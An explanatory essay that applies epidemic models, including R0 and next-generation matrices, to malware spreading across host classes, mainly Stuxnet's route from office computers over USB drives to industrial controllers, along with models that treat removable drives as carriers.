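# Malware that spreads between kinds of device, and what it shows about epidemic models with several host types

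## How epidemic models handle several kinds of host

Malware is software that acts on a computer against its owner's wishes, and some of it spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. A worm is a program that does this unaided. According to an industrial-security standard reproduced in IADC Lexicon's *Worm*, it can run independently and can put "a complete working version of itself" onto other hosts on a network. A virus depends on other programs. According to NIST's *virus*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, it inserts a copy of itself into other programs and runs when somebody starts one of them. A host is whatever the malware infects. It is usually a computer, but it can also be a camera, a cloud account or a package of shared software code, and some worms spread from one kind of host to another.

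Shoch and Hupp of Xerox PARC coined the term "worm" in 1982 for harmless programs that did maintenance across a local network, according to *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003). The first well-known hostile worm followed in 1988 and infected several thousand machines. On 19 July 2001, the Code-Red worm infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours, according to *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and claffy).

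By that time researchers had been borrowing from epidemiology, the study of how disease spreads through populations, for about ten years. Malware and disease outbreaks grow in a similar way. Early on, every infected host tries to infect others, so the rate of new infections is proportional to the number of existing ones; later, few uninfected hosts remain and growth slows. Researchers also had a practical motive, since epidemiology could guide defences. The spread of a disease depends mainly on how vulnerable the population is, how long an infected individual stays infectious and how fast it infects others, and Moore and colleagues matched these factors to prevention, treatment and containment respectively. In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) called for a computer-security counterpart to the US Centers for Disease Control.

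### One class of host, and the threshold

The simplest models treat all hosts as alike. The standard one, from which Rozan, Simoy and colleagues (2025) start in *Modeling Epidemics on Multiplex Networks*, splits the population into a susceptible share S, an infected share I and a recovered share R. Two rates move hosts between these. The transmission rate β is the number of hosts that one infected host infects per day while nearly all the others are still susceptible. The removal rate γ is the rate at which infected hosts stop spreading the malware, through cleaning, patching, shutdown or revoked access. If hosts stay infectious for four days on average, γ is a quarter per day. The infected share then changes as

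dI/dt = βSI − γI.

At the start of an outbreak S is close to 1, so the infected share grows if β/γ is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. This ratio is the basic reproduction number, R0, the expected number of new infections that one infected host causes while it is infectious in an otherwise clean population. If a worm spreads from each infected host to an average of one new host every two days, and survives on each host for four days, its R0 is 2. If administrators cut that survival time to a day and a half, R0 falls to 0.75 and the outbreak dies out.

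R0 measures infections per generation, not per day, so a worm with an R0 of 3 and a generation of one month spreads more slowly than one with an R0 of 1.5 and a generation of one hour.

White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, tested this model at IBM on the viruses of the diskette era. In their version, a cleaned machine can be infected again immediately. This leaves R0 unchanged, since R0 concerns only the first steps of an outbreak. In a simulation of 100 machines with a transmission rate five times the removal rate, the virus spread and then levelled off. With full mixing, it would level off at 80 infected machines, where each infects one other on average before it is cleaned. When the transmission rate was 10 per cent below the removal rate, the virus reached a few machines and died out.

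The IBM group also had six years of incident records from several hundred thousand PCs. Thousands of viruses existed, but fewer than one in ten had ever turned up in an incident. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes this partly to many viruses falling below the threshold. This supports the model only indirectly, because a virus that exists mostly in anti-virus researchers' collections may never have had a serious chance to spread.

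Moore and colleagues doubted that the threshold mattered much for worms. A worm doesn't need a human to hand over a diskette, so it spreads many orders of magnitude faster than the old viruses did, while people clean machines at roughly the old speed. For Code-Red they dropped removal from the model and wrote the transmission rate as β = rN/2³², where r is the number of addresses an infected host probes per unit of time, N is the number of vulnerable hosts and 2³² is the number of possible internet addresses. With about 360,000 vulnerable hosts, roughly one random probe in 12,000 finds a target. Their objection seems right for the first day of a fast worm, when R0 is so far above 1 that no patching campaign could bring it down in time. It is weaker for the following months, or for worms that have to wait for a person to act.

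They also measured how far a single outbreak can stray from the average in 100 simulations of a worm like Code-Red. After four hours, the worm had infected an average of 55 per cent of vulnerable hosts, and in 95 of the 100 runs it had infected no more than 80 per cent. The runs differed because of a few lucky hits early on. Chance can also keep an outbreak small, so an R0 above 1 makes a large outbreak possible but not certain. The threshold theorem, as Neal and Theparod (2019) state it in *The basic reproduction number, R0, in structured populations*, is that the probability of a major outbreak is above zero if and only if R0 is above 1.

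### The next-generation matrix

A model of a worm that infects both office computers and factory controllers needs more than one β and more than one γ, because the worm has several host classes. A host class is a group of devices, accounts or packages that the malware infects, and that defenders clean, in the same way and at similar rates. Some infections spread within a class. Infections that a host of one class causes in another are called between-class transmission.

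Adding everything up into one count of "new infections per host" fails here, because a new infection in one class may go on to cause many more and a new infection in the other hardly any. Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Metz (1990), in *On the definition and the computation of the basic reproduction ratio R0*, solved the problem by keeping the counts apart. They put them into what epidemiologists now call the next-generation matrix, K. The entry in row i and column j is the expected number of new infections in class i that one infected host of class j causes during its infectious life. (Some authors, Neal and Theparod among them, swap rows and columns. The results are the same.)

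Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Roberts (2010), in *The construction of next-generation matrices for compartmental epidemic models*, explain how to derive the matrix entries from the parts of a model, and recommend doing it by plain reasoning where possible. For a single newly infected individual, this means multiplying the probability that it becomes infectious, the rate at which it then infects members of the receiving class, and the average time it stays infectious. For malware, the natural factors are contacts per day, the chance that a contact succeeds, and days until removal.

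This example uses invented numbers for two classes of host, and assumes that one contact in ten causes an infection. A class 1 host stays infectious for two days and contacts three class 1 hosts and four class 2 hosts each day, so it causes 3 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.6 infections in class 1 and 4 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.8 in class 2. A class 2 host stays infectious for one day and contacts five class 1 hosts and three class 2 hosts, so it causes 0.5 infections in class 1 and 0.3 in class 2.

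| | One infected host of class 1 | One infected host of class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| New infections in class 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| New infections in class 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Left to itself, each class is below the threshold: 0.6 in the first, 0.3 in the second. Yet the two together can sustain an outbreak. Start with one infected host of class 1. The next generation has on average 0.6 infections in class 1 and 0.8 in class 2, the one after that 0.76 and 0.72, then 0.82 and 0.82. The two numbers draw level, and from there on each generation is about 1.1 times the size of the last. That factor is the largest eigenvalue of K, the number by which K multiplies a mix of hosts once the mix has stopped changing, and it is how Diekmann and his co-authors defined R0 in 1990. For a two-by-two matrix it follows from the trace (the sum of the diagonal, here 0.9) and the determinant (0.6 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.22):

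R0 = ½ (0.9 + √(0.9² + 4 × 0.22)) = ½ (0.9 + 1.3) = 1.1.

The definition also clarifies what "typical" means when R0 is described as the number of infections caused by a typical infected host. It refers to an average over the settled mix of classes. A class 1 host causes 1.4 infections in total and a class 2 host causes 0.8, so the average in the settled mix, which is half of each, is 1.1.

An argument in the 1990 paper by Diekmann and colleagues, about infections that spread mostly within groups, helps show how two classes of host can sustain an outbreak together when neither could alone. If a class 1 host causes 0.6 infections in its own class, those cause 0.36 more, and so on, the chain comes to 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 hosts, including the first. Each of these 2.5 hosts causes 0.8 infections in class 2, which makes 2. Class 2 hosts each cause 0.3 infections in their own class, so each of those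 2 starts a chain of 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.43, hosts. Each host in these chains causes 0.5 infections in class 1. One class 1 host therefore leads to about 1.43 class 1 infections by way of class 2, which is enough for the outbreak to grow. It would stop growing if the 0.5 fell to 0.35.

A class's removal rate affects every entry in its column, because a host that is cleaned sooner infects fewer hosts of every class. If defenders halve the infectious time in class 1, both entries in its column, 0.6 and 0.8, halve and R0 drops from 1.1 to 0.75. Halving the infectious time in class 2 instead lowers R0 only to 0.88. Defenders would need all four entries to predict this difference.

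### When the crossing runs one way

If the return entry is 0, class 1 infects class 2 but class 2 does not infect class 1. Without a loop between the classes, R0 is the larger of the two diagonal entries, 0.6, so no outbreak can sustain itself.

The malware still reaches class 2. One seed in class 1 yields an expected 2.5 infections there, including the seed, as before. These cause an average of 2 infections in class 2, and further spread within that class raises the total to about 2.9. On average, then, the outbreak infects slightly more hosts in class 2 than in class 1, where it began. If the number of new infections per host follows a Poisson distribution, about three seeds in ten never lead to an infection in class 2. But an attacker can plant more than one seed, and ten give an expected 29 infections in class 2, with R0 still at 0.6.

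R0 is therefore the wrong measure of risk to a small, valuable class of hosts behind a bridge, because a one-way bridge can deliver malware to them without any epidemic. This holds even if class 2 consists of dead-end hosts, which can be infected but cannot infect others. The 0.3 then becomes 0, but the expected number of arrivals is still 2.

An R0 above 1 can also be misleading when infection can cross between classes in only one direction. Suppose class 1 has an own-class number of 1.2 and class 2 keeps its 0.3. R0 is then 1.2, but an infection introduced into class 2 dies out there because it can't reach class 1. Diekmann and colleagues therefore specified that an R0 above 1 means any introduction can start an epidemic only if infection can get from every class to every other, directly or through other classes.

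Values of R0 from different papers may not be comparable, because papers count infections differently. In a disease that passes only back and forth between a host and a vector such as an insect, both diagonal entries of the next-generation matrix are zero, and R0 is the square root of the product of the other two. Older work on such diseases used the product itself, which counts two generations as one. More generally, the modeller has to decide what is a new infection and what is the continuation of an old one. *The Failure of R0* gives an artificial example that adds five new infections per infected individual and five deaths that cancel them. With a transmission rate of 2 and a removal rate of 1, this changes R0 from 2 to about 1.17 without changing the outbreak. The two methods always agree on whether R0 is above 1, but readers learn little else from a worm's reported R0 of 2 unless they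 know what the paper counted as a new infection.

### What the models take for granted

Four assumptions carry most of the weight when this apparatus moves from disease to malware.

The entries of K describe classes whose properties stay fixed throughout the outbreak. The Brain virus of the late 1980s shows how this assumption can fail. Brain spread when people started their PCs from infected diskettes. As PCs with hard disks became standard, people rarely started them from diskettes, and Brain faded, although White and colleagues had only anecdotal figures for the decline. The mathematics can allow for hosts that change class while infected, if we know how often they do.

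The basic model assumes random contact, so an infected host is equally likely to reach any host of a given class. Code-Red came close to this because it picked addresses at random. Its successor, Code-Red II, preferred nearby addresses, which Moore and colleagues thought could be handled by rescaling β. The IBM group had found that where people share software only locally, infections can grow roughly linearly rather than exponentially, and rescaling β can't turn exponential growth into linear growth. The two findings probably concern different situations, because a worm that prefers nearby addresses still probes some distant ones, while diskettes passed between colleagues spread a virus only locally.

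For the same average number of contacts, R0 is also higher when some hosts have more contacts than others. For hosts with k contacts a day, Rozan and colleagues give R0 as β/γ times (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩, where angle brackets denote averages and β is now the rate per contact. If every host has 6 contacts, the second factor is 5. If half have 2 and half have 10, the average is still 6, but the factor rises to about 7.7.

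The entries of K count only infections that one host passes to another. An operator who breaks into machines directly, or who releases the malware again each week from their own server, causes infections that don't belong in K and should be modelled as new seeds. These infections may look like host-to-host spread in an incident log, and an analyst who counts them that way will overestimate R0.

*Constant removal.* A fixed γ means that an infected host has the same chance of being cleaned today as on any other day. In early 1992 the press predicted that a virus called Michelangelo would wipe data from vast numbers of PCs on 6 March. People rushed to buy anti-virus software, and in the two weeks before that date reports of viruses of all kinds reached record levels because so many more people were checking for them. Organisations can also create surges in detection deliberately, by checking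 the neighbours of every machine found infected. The 1993 IBM study offered this as a possible explanation of why well-protected businesses had so few infections.

Three sets of outbreaks challenge these assumptions. Stuxnet travelled on USB drives into industrial control networks that had no connection to the internet. Mirai was a single worm that infected internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers. The credential-stealing worms take passwords, keys or tokens that give access to a machine, account or package registry, and use them to move between servers, cloud accounts and software packages.

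## Stuxnet: USB drives as a bridge into isolated networks

Stuxnet was a Windows worm built to sabotage industrial machinery, most likely the uranium enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. The anti-virus company VirusBlokAda reported it in June 2010, after it had been spreading for at least a year. Its target computers had no internet connection, so the attackers could not control it once it entered their isolated networks and had to build everything it needed into each copy. The *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), by Falliere, O Murchu and Chien of the security company Symantec, is the main account of its spread. It analyzes the worm's code and traces thousands of its infections.

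### The route as a matrix

Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers run the motors and valves of a plant. Engineers write a controller's program on a Windows computer, using Step 7 software for Siemens controllers, and load it through a data cable. The controller keeps running if they then unplug the Windows computer. Most of these Windows computers were not connected to a network, so staff moved data to and from them on USB drives.

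Symantec inferred a likely route from the worm's features, but labelled it speculation. Stuxnet enters an organisation on one computer and spreads over the local network to other office computers. It copies itself onto USB drives plugged into those computers, and someone eventually plugs one of the drives into an engineering computer. It also inserts itself into Step 7 project files, which infect other computers when people open them there. From the engineering computer, it writes its own code into the controller and hides that code from anyone who uses the same computer to check.

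Stuxnet has three host classes: office computers, engineering computers without a network connection, and controllers. A USB drive is a carrier, because it passes Stuxnet on without running it. A modeler can leave drives out of the next-generation matrix by attributing each infection that arrives by drive to the computer that infected the drive. Some models instead give drives their own equations. Nobody has measured the values represented by the letters in this table.

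| | One infected office computer | One infected engineering computer | One infected controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| New infections in office computers | a (network, drives, project files) | b (drives, project files) | 0 |
| New infections in engineering computers | c (drives, project files) | d (drives, project files) | 0 |
| New infections in controllers | 0 | e (data cable) | 0 |

The controllers' column is all zeros, so they are dead-end hosts. Stuxnet puts blocks of code into a controller that change how the machinery runs, but these blocks contain no copy of the Windows worm that could travel back. When the sabotage starts on one controller, it starts almost simultaneously on the others on the same cable because the Windows computer writes to each in turn, not because it spreads between controllers.

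With that column at zero, the largest eigenvalue depends only on the two classes of computer:

R0 = ½ (a + d + √((a − d)² + 4bc)).

The entry e does not appear in R0, as with any one-way crossing, although it mattered most to Stuxnet's makers. Cleaning controllers would not change R0 either, but it would matter a great deal to the plant's owner, because Stuxnet's code stays in a controller after somebody has cleaned the computer that put it there.

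For most sites, e was probably zero as well. Stuxnet altered only certain Siemens controller models, and only if they were connected to at least 33 frequency converters (devices that set motor speed) from either of two manufacturers. *How Stuxnet Spreads* (Byres, Ginter and Langill, 2011) reports that Siemens knew of at least 22 sites with infected control systems. This is good evidence that the worm repeatedly crossed into industrial networks, but it does not show how many controllers the worm changed, since a control system also includes Windows computers.

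Byres and colleagues described the worm as spreading slowly between sites, where it typically depended on USB drives, and quickly within a site, where it had several network routes. They expected it to reach an office network's print and file servers within hours. This suggests that a was much larger than c, but does not give a value for either.

Their study also gives reason to doubt that c depended only on drives. They imagined a plant that followed Siemens's security guidance and looked for ways the worm could still get in. In their main scenario, an employee brings the worm into the office on a USB drive, and it then enters the protected zone between the office and the plant through a manager's ordinary database connection. Contractors' laptops and shared project files offered other routes. Because the plant was hypothetical, none of this is evidence of what happened in Iran. Still, a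 model in which drives are the only bridge would overstate how much banning them could achieve at a plant like that one.

### Limits written into the code

Some of Stuxnet's parameters are known exactly because Symantec found them in the worm's code. The most important ones limited its spread by USB drive.

Stuxnet deleted itself from a USB drive once the drive had infected three computers. This capped the number of computers each infected drive could infect, but one computer could still infect any number of drives. The cap's effect depended on how widely drives travelled. If a drive has a 50 per cent chance of reaching a vulnerable computer, and the same chance of reaching another after each infection, it infects an average of one computer without the cap and 0.875 with it. If the chance is 90 per cent, the cap cuts the average from 9 to about 2.4. The cap therefore mainly limited the few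 drives that travelled most widely, which contribute most to the increase in R0 caused by uneven contact.

An infected computer could infect drives only during the first 21 days of its own infection. If computers stay infected for 100 days on average, with the constant chance of cleaning that the basic model assumes, they can infect drives for an average of only 19 days. If defenders reduce the average infection to 10 days, computers can infect drives for an average of 8.8 days. Cleaning computers ten times faster would therefore only about halve the spread by drive, because the worm's 21-day limit already keeps that period short. The limit also means that an infected computer changed class after 21 days, from one that spread the worm by network and drive to one that spread it by network alone.

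Stuxnet stopped infecting drives on 24 June 2012, and its installer would not run after that date. In the model, every entry for computers drops to zero on that day, however large R0 was the day before. This assumes that each computer's clock is right.

Other conditions set the size of the susceptible population. Stuxnet exited on 64-bit computers, for example, so those were never hosts at all.

All these numbers are upper bounds on parts of the matrix. To calculate a or c from them, we would also need to know how many drives people plugged into an infected computer in three weeks and where those drives went next, and no program stores that information.

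### The version that spread only through project files

*Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, 2013) describes an older version of Stuxnet that Symantec researchers had found. Somebody had submitted it to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, and the attackers had registered its control servers two years earlier. It tampered with the valves of an enrichment plant instead of changing the centrifuges' speed. It spread only by infecting Step 7 projects, which moved between computers on USB drives or when people shared them, for instance by email.

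| Version | Date | Spread by removable drive | Spread by local network | Stop date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | In circulation by November 2007 | Only inside Step 7 projects | Updates to infected computers only | 4 July 2009 |
| 1.001 | Compiled June 2009 | Own files, using Windows's autorun feature | Yes | 24 June 2012 |
| 1.100 and 1.101 | Compiled March and April 2010 | Own files, which ran when someone viewed the drive | Yes | 24 June 2012 |

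An office computer without Siemens software was hardly a host for version 0.5, because the worm relied on that software to open the infected project and run the worm's code. The matrix for this version therefore includes only engineering computers and controllers, and the contact rate is the rate at which engineers exchange projects. Version 1.001, compiled twelve days before the old version was due to stop, added ordinary Windows computers as a large new class of hosts. This helps an attacker because office computers are numerous and networked, so they can keep an outbreak going near the target even if engineers rarely swap files.

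Spreading more widely probably also got the worm noticed sooner. Version 0.5 went unrecognised for about five years after somebody uploaded it, whereas VirusBlokAda reported the later worm within a year of version 1.001 and less than four months after version 1.100. The basic model treats the transmission rate and the removal rate as separate. Here they were probably linked, because a worm on many more computers has more chances of being noticed, and removal speeds up once anti-virus companies know what to look for. We can't tell from one worm how strong the link is. Version 0.5 may also have escaped notice because it infected very few computers.

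### Two counts of the same outbreak

Each time Stuxnet infected a computer, it added the time, the computer's name and its domain name to a log that it carried with it. A domain is a group of computers that an organisation manages together. Every copy therefore contained a record of its path from the first infected computer. By February 2011 Symantec had collected 3,280 distinct copies, from which it reconstructed about 12,000 infections. These all descended from 10 initial infections at five organisations. The logs contained 1,800 different domain names.

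Symantec also counted infected computers by monitoring traffic to the control servers through which Stuxnet's makers could send updates. Between 20 July 2010, when monitoring began, and 29 September, it saw about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran. They connected from more than 40,000 internet addresses in over 155 countries.

The figures of 100,000 and 12,000 cover different sets of computers. Monitoring produced the larger figure, and it could only detect computers that were able to reach the internet, which excludes the isolated engineering computers that Stuxnet was designed to reach. The logs behind the figure of 12,000 could include such a computer if the worm later spread from it or somebody recovered a copy from it, but they miss most of the outbreak.

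At least 15 per cent of the recorded infections crossed from one domain to another, because Stuxnet started in at most five domains and must have reached each of the other 1,795 or so from elsewhere. Symantec attributed this to contact between partner organisations, since the worm could not spread across the open internet. But a crossing between organisations could easily be from one office computer to another, and so within a single host class. None of the log fields that Symantec identified recorded whether the worm had arrived by drive or over a network, although an entry could name an infected project file.

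On 22 August 2010, new infections in Iran stopped appearing in the server data. Symantec thought that Iran had most likely blocked outgoing connections to the control servers. This is much easier to believe than a sudden end to transmission, because cleaning computers takes time and never reaches all of them at once, whereas a national block can cut off every infected computer from the servers in a day. The worm would have kept spreading through drives and local networks as before, but anybody fitting an epidemic model to the Iranian curve would conclude that transmission had ended overnight. The count ran for another five weeks without new Iranian cases, so Iran's true share was probably higher than 60 per cent.

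The start date of monitoring also makes it harder to estimate R0 from the server data. R0 describes spread before defenders respond, but by 20 July, when monitoring began, anti-virus companies had been detecting Stuxnet for a week. Microsoft then released a patch on 2 August for the flaw that the 2010 versions used on USB drives.

### Why the infection tree does not reveal R0

We might estimate a reproduction number from a record of who infected whom by averaging the number of computers that each computer infected. Stuxnet's record has 12,000 infections, and every one except the 10 seeds has exactly one recorded parent, so the average must be 11,990/12,000, or about 0.9992, regardless of which computers infected which.

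This figure follows from the counting alone, so it doesn't show that the outbreak was just below the threshold. Any set of trees with 10 roots and 12,000 members has an average of 1 − 10/12,000 recorded offspring per member. If a worm infects exactly two new computers from each old one, its reproduction number is 2. After nine generations, 10 seeds have grown to 10,230 infected computers, but the average number of recorded offspring is 0.9990. The average is below 2 because the newest generation makes up half of the infected computers and hasn't infected any others yet.

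The calculation would give a fair estimate if Stuxnet's R0 had always been below 1, the worm had finished spreading and the log was complete. When R0 is below 1, each seed's chain averages 1/(1 − R0) infections, and setting 10/(1 − R0) equal to 12,000 gives 0.9992 again. But the log was certainly incomplete, and Symantec expected the worm to keep spreading through unpatched computers.

The shape of the infection tree is no more informative. Symantec's drawing of it showed mostly straight chains, in which each computer had infected only one other. Symantec attributed this partly to the worm's limits on drives but thought that the small number of recovered copies probably mattered more. Mathematical work on email petitions supports that view. Like copies of the worm, copies of a petition carry their own history, because each lists everyone who has signed it so far. Researchers who reconstructed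 the spread of one petition found that more than 94 per cent of signers had exactly one recorded successor. *Summarizing Diverging String Sequences, with Applications to Chain-Letter Petitions* (2020) describes two lines of explanation for this shape, one based on random branching and the other on the rarity of sampled copies.

Kleinberg, Chierichetti and Liben-Nowell, in *Reconstructing Patterns of Information Diffusion from Incomplete Observations* (2011), assumed that each copy has the same small chance of being found and that every copy found exposes its whole path back to the root. They proved that as this chance approaches zero, the share of recorded members with a single recorded successor approaches 100 per cent. Rare discovery is enough to produce this pattern in a tree of any shape, as long as the number of successors per member is limited.

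An example with numbers similar to Stuxnet's shows why. If 100,000 computers were infected and each of the 3,280 copies came from a different one, investigators had copies from about 3 per cent of them. Suppose that one computer infects two others, and each of those starts a branch of seven computers, including itself. The chance that investigators recover at least one copy from a given branch is 1 − 0.97⁷, or about 19 per cent. Usually they recover nothing from either branch. When they do recover something, it comes from only one branch in 89 per cent of cases, and the first computer then appears to have infected one other instead of two. Investigators can detect forks mainly near the root, where the branches are large enough for them to have recovered copies from both.

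Earlier simulations by Golub and Jackson produced similar chains from outbreaks close to the threshold. But we can't infer from Stuxnet's chains that R0 was about 1, because the theorem shows that a fast outbreak would also look like this if few enough copies turned up.

The same paper also gives a way to estimate the true size of an incomplete tree. Kleinberg and colleagues look at the recorded members who are not at the end of a chain. These members are visible whether or not anyone found their own copy, so the share whose own copy was found is a fair estimate of the sampling rate. For an anti-war petition with 18,119 recorded signers, the method gave a total of about 173,000.

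Estimating the size of the Stuxnet outbreak requires the number of chain ends, which is missing. If there were 3,000, then 280 of the remaining 9,000 computers yielded a sample of their own, a rate of 3.1 per cent, and the whole outbreak was about 105,000 infections. With 2,500 chain ends, the estimate drops to about 40,000. Both estimates assume that every infected computer was equally likely to yield a sample, which can't be quite right, because computers whose owners used anti-virus software and sent in suspicious files were much more likely to yield one. Even an exact figure for the outbreak's size would not be enough to determine R0.

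### Ten seeds and one large outbreak

The logs make it possible to distinguish the attackers' own releases from the worm's later spread, which few incident records do. The 10 initial infections, from June 2009 to May 2010, are seeds and so belong outside the matrix.

One seed, the version compiled in March 2010 that entered at a single organisation, accounts for 69 per cent of all recorded infections, or about 8,300. The other nine seeds share the remaining 3,700. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014), based on more than 2,000 files the security company had collected, identifies the organisation as Behpajooh, an industrial automation company in Isfahan. The attackers also infected Behpajooh in June 2009 and May 2010, but the worm hardly spread either time. Symantec noted that the April 2010 version, which the attackers used in May, was almost identical to the March one. Differences in the code therefore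 can't explain much of the gap between the March and April versions' results.

Kaspersky thinks the explanation lies in the next network the worm reached. On 24 April 2010 it passed from Behpajooh to a network that probably belonged to Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steel maker, which had a huge number of computers and links to dozens of other companies. From there it reached thousands of systems within two or three months. Infections at two other automation companies, Neda and Control-Gostar Jahed, did not spread beyond those companies, as far as the recovered logs show. Symantec suggested that the March seed may have started in a department with looser security, or that the few recovered samples gave a distorted picture.

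Timing may also have contributed. The March seed had 51 more days to spread than the May one before anti-virus companies began to detect the worm in July. If infections doubled every two weeks, the extra time alone would have made its outbreak about twelve times as large. The spread of a single version from a single company ranged from almost nothing to most of a worldwide outbreak, so an average entry in K would have predicted neither result.

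It is less clear how the attackers delivered the worm. Symantec believed that someone had plugged one infected USB drive into three computers at the fifth organisation. But the first infection came only 12 hours after the makers compiled the worm, and Kaspersky argues that no drive could have travelled from them to the victim so quickly. The 12-hour figure depends on two computers' clocks, and Symantec warned that wrong clocks or time zones could distort any of these times. The two companies' dates for the infection of Control-Gostar Jahed also differ by 12 days.

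### Into Natanz, or out of it

According to Grooten (2014), in *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets*, O Murchu concluded from the logs that all the infections had begun outside the Natanz plant. On this account, the attackers infected companies that did business with Iran's nuclear programme and relied on people, drives and project files to carry the worm inside. Early reports had claimed instead that Stuxnet escaped from the plant and then spread around the world.

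The gaps in the sample do little to weaken this. Every recovered copy records the first computer in its chain of infection. If even 1 per cent of infections descended from a computer inside Natanz, a random sample of 3,280 copies should contain about 33 that began there. The sample was not random, but it would have to be extremely skewed to miss the source of a worldwide outbreak. It could easily miss a copy that somebody carried into the plant by hand and that never left. We can therefore tell from the evidence where the outbreak began, but not whether the attackers also had a more direct way into the plant.

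The fifth organisation, though outside the plant, may have been part of the nuclear programme. Kaspersky could not determine whether it was Kala Naft or Kala Electric, but thought Kala Electric more likely. Kala Electric was the main manufacturer of Iran's centrifuges, and development work continued at its site after much of that work had moved to Natanz.

In a weaker form of the escape story, the worm entered Natanz from a contractor and then left on a drive, so its chains of infection still began outside. The code allowed this, because an infected engineering computer would infect the drives that people plugged into it (entry b in the matrix). But for the branch behind most of the recorded infections, the logs show a route that doesn't require Natanz, from Behpajooh to the steel company, then to other Iranian businesses, and by July 2010 to companies in Russia and Belarus.

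## Mathematical models of computers and removable drives

Some models of worms count infected USB drives separately from infected computers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2011) did this in *Influence of removable devices on computer worms*. Wang, Xue and Xue (2023), in *Dynamic analysis and optimal control of worm propagation model with saturated incidence rate*, credit them with the first model to treat removable drives as carriers in their own right.

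*Influence of Removable Devices′ Heterouse on the Propagation of Malware* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2013) describes the 2011 model as a combination of two standard ones. Computers go from susceptible to infected to recovered, as in the basic model. Drives go from susceptible to infected and back, because a cleaned drive can be infected again. The worm can also scan the network for new computers.

### Two steps to each new computer

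Without the network scanning and the replacement of old equipment, the core of such a model is one equation for infected computers and one for infected drives:

dI/dt = pVS/N − γI

dV/dt = qI(M − V)/M − κV

Here I is the number of infected computers and S the number of susceptible ones, out of N in total. V is the number of infected drives out of M. Early in the outbreak, an infected drive infects p computers per day and an infected computer infects q drives per day. The removal rates are γ for computers and κ for drives. This gives the next-generation matrix:

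| | One infected computer | One infected drive |
|---|---|---|
| New infections in computers | 0 | p/κ |
| New infections in drives | q/γ | 0 |

Applying the matrix twice follows the infection from computers to drives and back, and multiplies the number of infected computers by (q/γ) × (p/κ). R0 is the factor for a single application, so it is the square root of that product.

Suppose an infected computer infects 0.4 drives a day for ten days, or 4 drives in total. An infected drive carries the worm for 20 days and infects one computer every 40 days, or 0.5 computers on average. (Stuxnet's three-computer limit would cap this average at 3.) The product is 2, and R0 is its square root, about 1.41. Starting from one infected computer, the next generations are 4 drives, 2 computers, 8 drives and 4 computers. The numbers rise and fall as the worm alternates between computers and drives, so no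 single generation grows by a factor of 1.41, but the outbreak doubles every two generations. At these rates, infections eventually double about every 25 days, whether a paper reports R0 as 2 or as 1.41.

The product also depends on how often people use drives. The worm can cross in either direction each time somebody plugs in a drive, so halving the use of drives halves both p and q. The product falls to a quarter of its original value and R0 to half. If drives only get clean when somebody plugs them into a protected computer, less use also means less cleaning, so the product falls only by half and R0 by about 30 per cent.

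### Direct spread and the two ways of counting

Most worms that use drives can also spread over a network, which makes the computer-to-computer entry nonzero. A model from 2020 adds this route and divides uninfected computers into weakly and strongly protected ones. Only weakly protected computers can catch the virus. Strongly protected computers clean infected drives plugged into them.

In the model's first numerical example, a sixth of computers are weakly protected before the outbreak, and there are as many drives as computers. An infected computer stays infected for 10 days and would infect 0.02 computers a day if all of them were weakly protected. Since only a sixth are, it infects 0.02 × 10 × 1/6, or 0.0333, computers in total. It also infects 0.05 drives a day, or 0.5 drives over the 10 days. An infected drive stays infected for 40 days and infects 0.005 computers a day, or 0.2 computers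 in total.

| | One infected computer | One infected drive |
|---|---|---|
| New infections in computers | 0.0333 | 0.2 |
| New infections in drives | 0.5 | 0 |

The 2020 model's R0 is 0.133, which is the number of computers that one infected computer goes on to infect, 0.0333 directly and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 through drives. This counts spread from computer to drive to computer as one generation. If each drive infection counts as its own generation, R0 is instead the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, ½ (0.0333 + √(0.0333² + 4 × 0.1)) = 0.333.

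The two values differ by a factor of 2.5, yet they always agree on whether the outbreak can sustain itself. Call the direct number x and the product of the two drive steps y. The first definition gives x + y. Under the second, R0 is the positive solution of

1 = x/R0 + y/R0².

The drive route takes two generations, so its term is divided by R0 twice. When R0 is 1, dividing by it changes nothing, and the equation becomes x + y = 1. Both measures therefore equal 1 under the same condition, and because both increase with x and y, they are otherwise either both above 1 or both below it. In the second example from 2020, x is about 3.8 and y is 8, so R0 is 11.8 by the first definition and 5.3 by the second.

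The choice affects how much prevention a reported R0 implies. Suppose a worm spreads only by drive and a paper reports an R0 of 4. If the paper counts from computer to computer, defenders need to cut the number of computers each drive infects to a quarter. If it counts each drive infection as a generation, each infected computer infects an average of 16 others through drives, so defenders need to cut the number of computers each drive infects to a sixteenth.

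In this model, strong protection also reduces spread by drive more than direct spread. If the strongly protected share of computers rises from a half to three quarters, direct spread halves because there are half as many targets. Spread by drive falls to a third of its earlier level because infected drives are also cleaned sooner. This assumes that up-to-date anti-virus software recognises the malware, which was not true of Stuxnet in its first year.

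### Carriers that infect each other

A USB drive passes malware only to computers, but some other carriers can pass it to one another. In *Modeling malware propagation using a carrier compartment*, Hernández Guillén and Martín del Rey (2017) consider devices whose operating system the malware does not target, such as iPhones reached by Android malware. Their model assumes that the malware does not damage these devices, but that they pass it on as readily as targeted devices do.

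The simulations use 1,001 devices, of which nine in ten run the targeted system and the rest are carriers. Targeted devices stay infected for about 33 hours on average, and carriers for 250 hours. When protection is weak enough for an outbreak, an infected carrier infects about 14.3 devices and an infected targeted device about 1.9. One in ten newly infected devices is a carrier, whichever type of device infected it, so R0 is the weighted average 0.1 × 14.3 + 0.9 × 1.9, or about 3.1, with no square root. When uninfected devices become immune five times as fast, R0 falls to 0.82 and the malware dies out.

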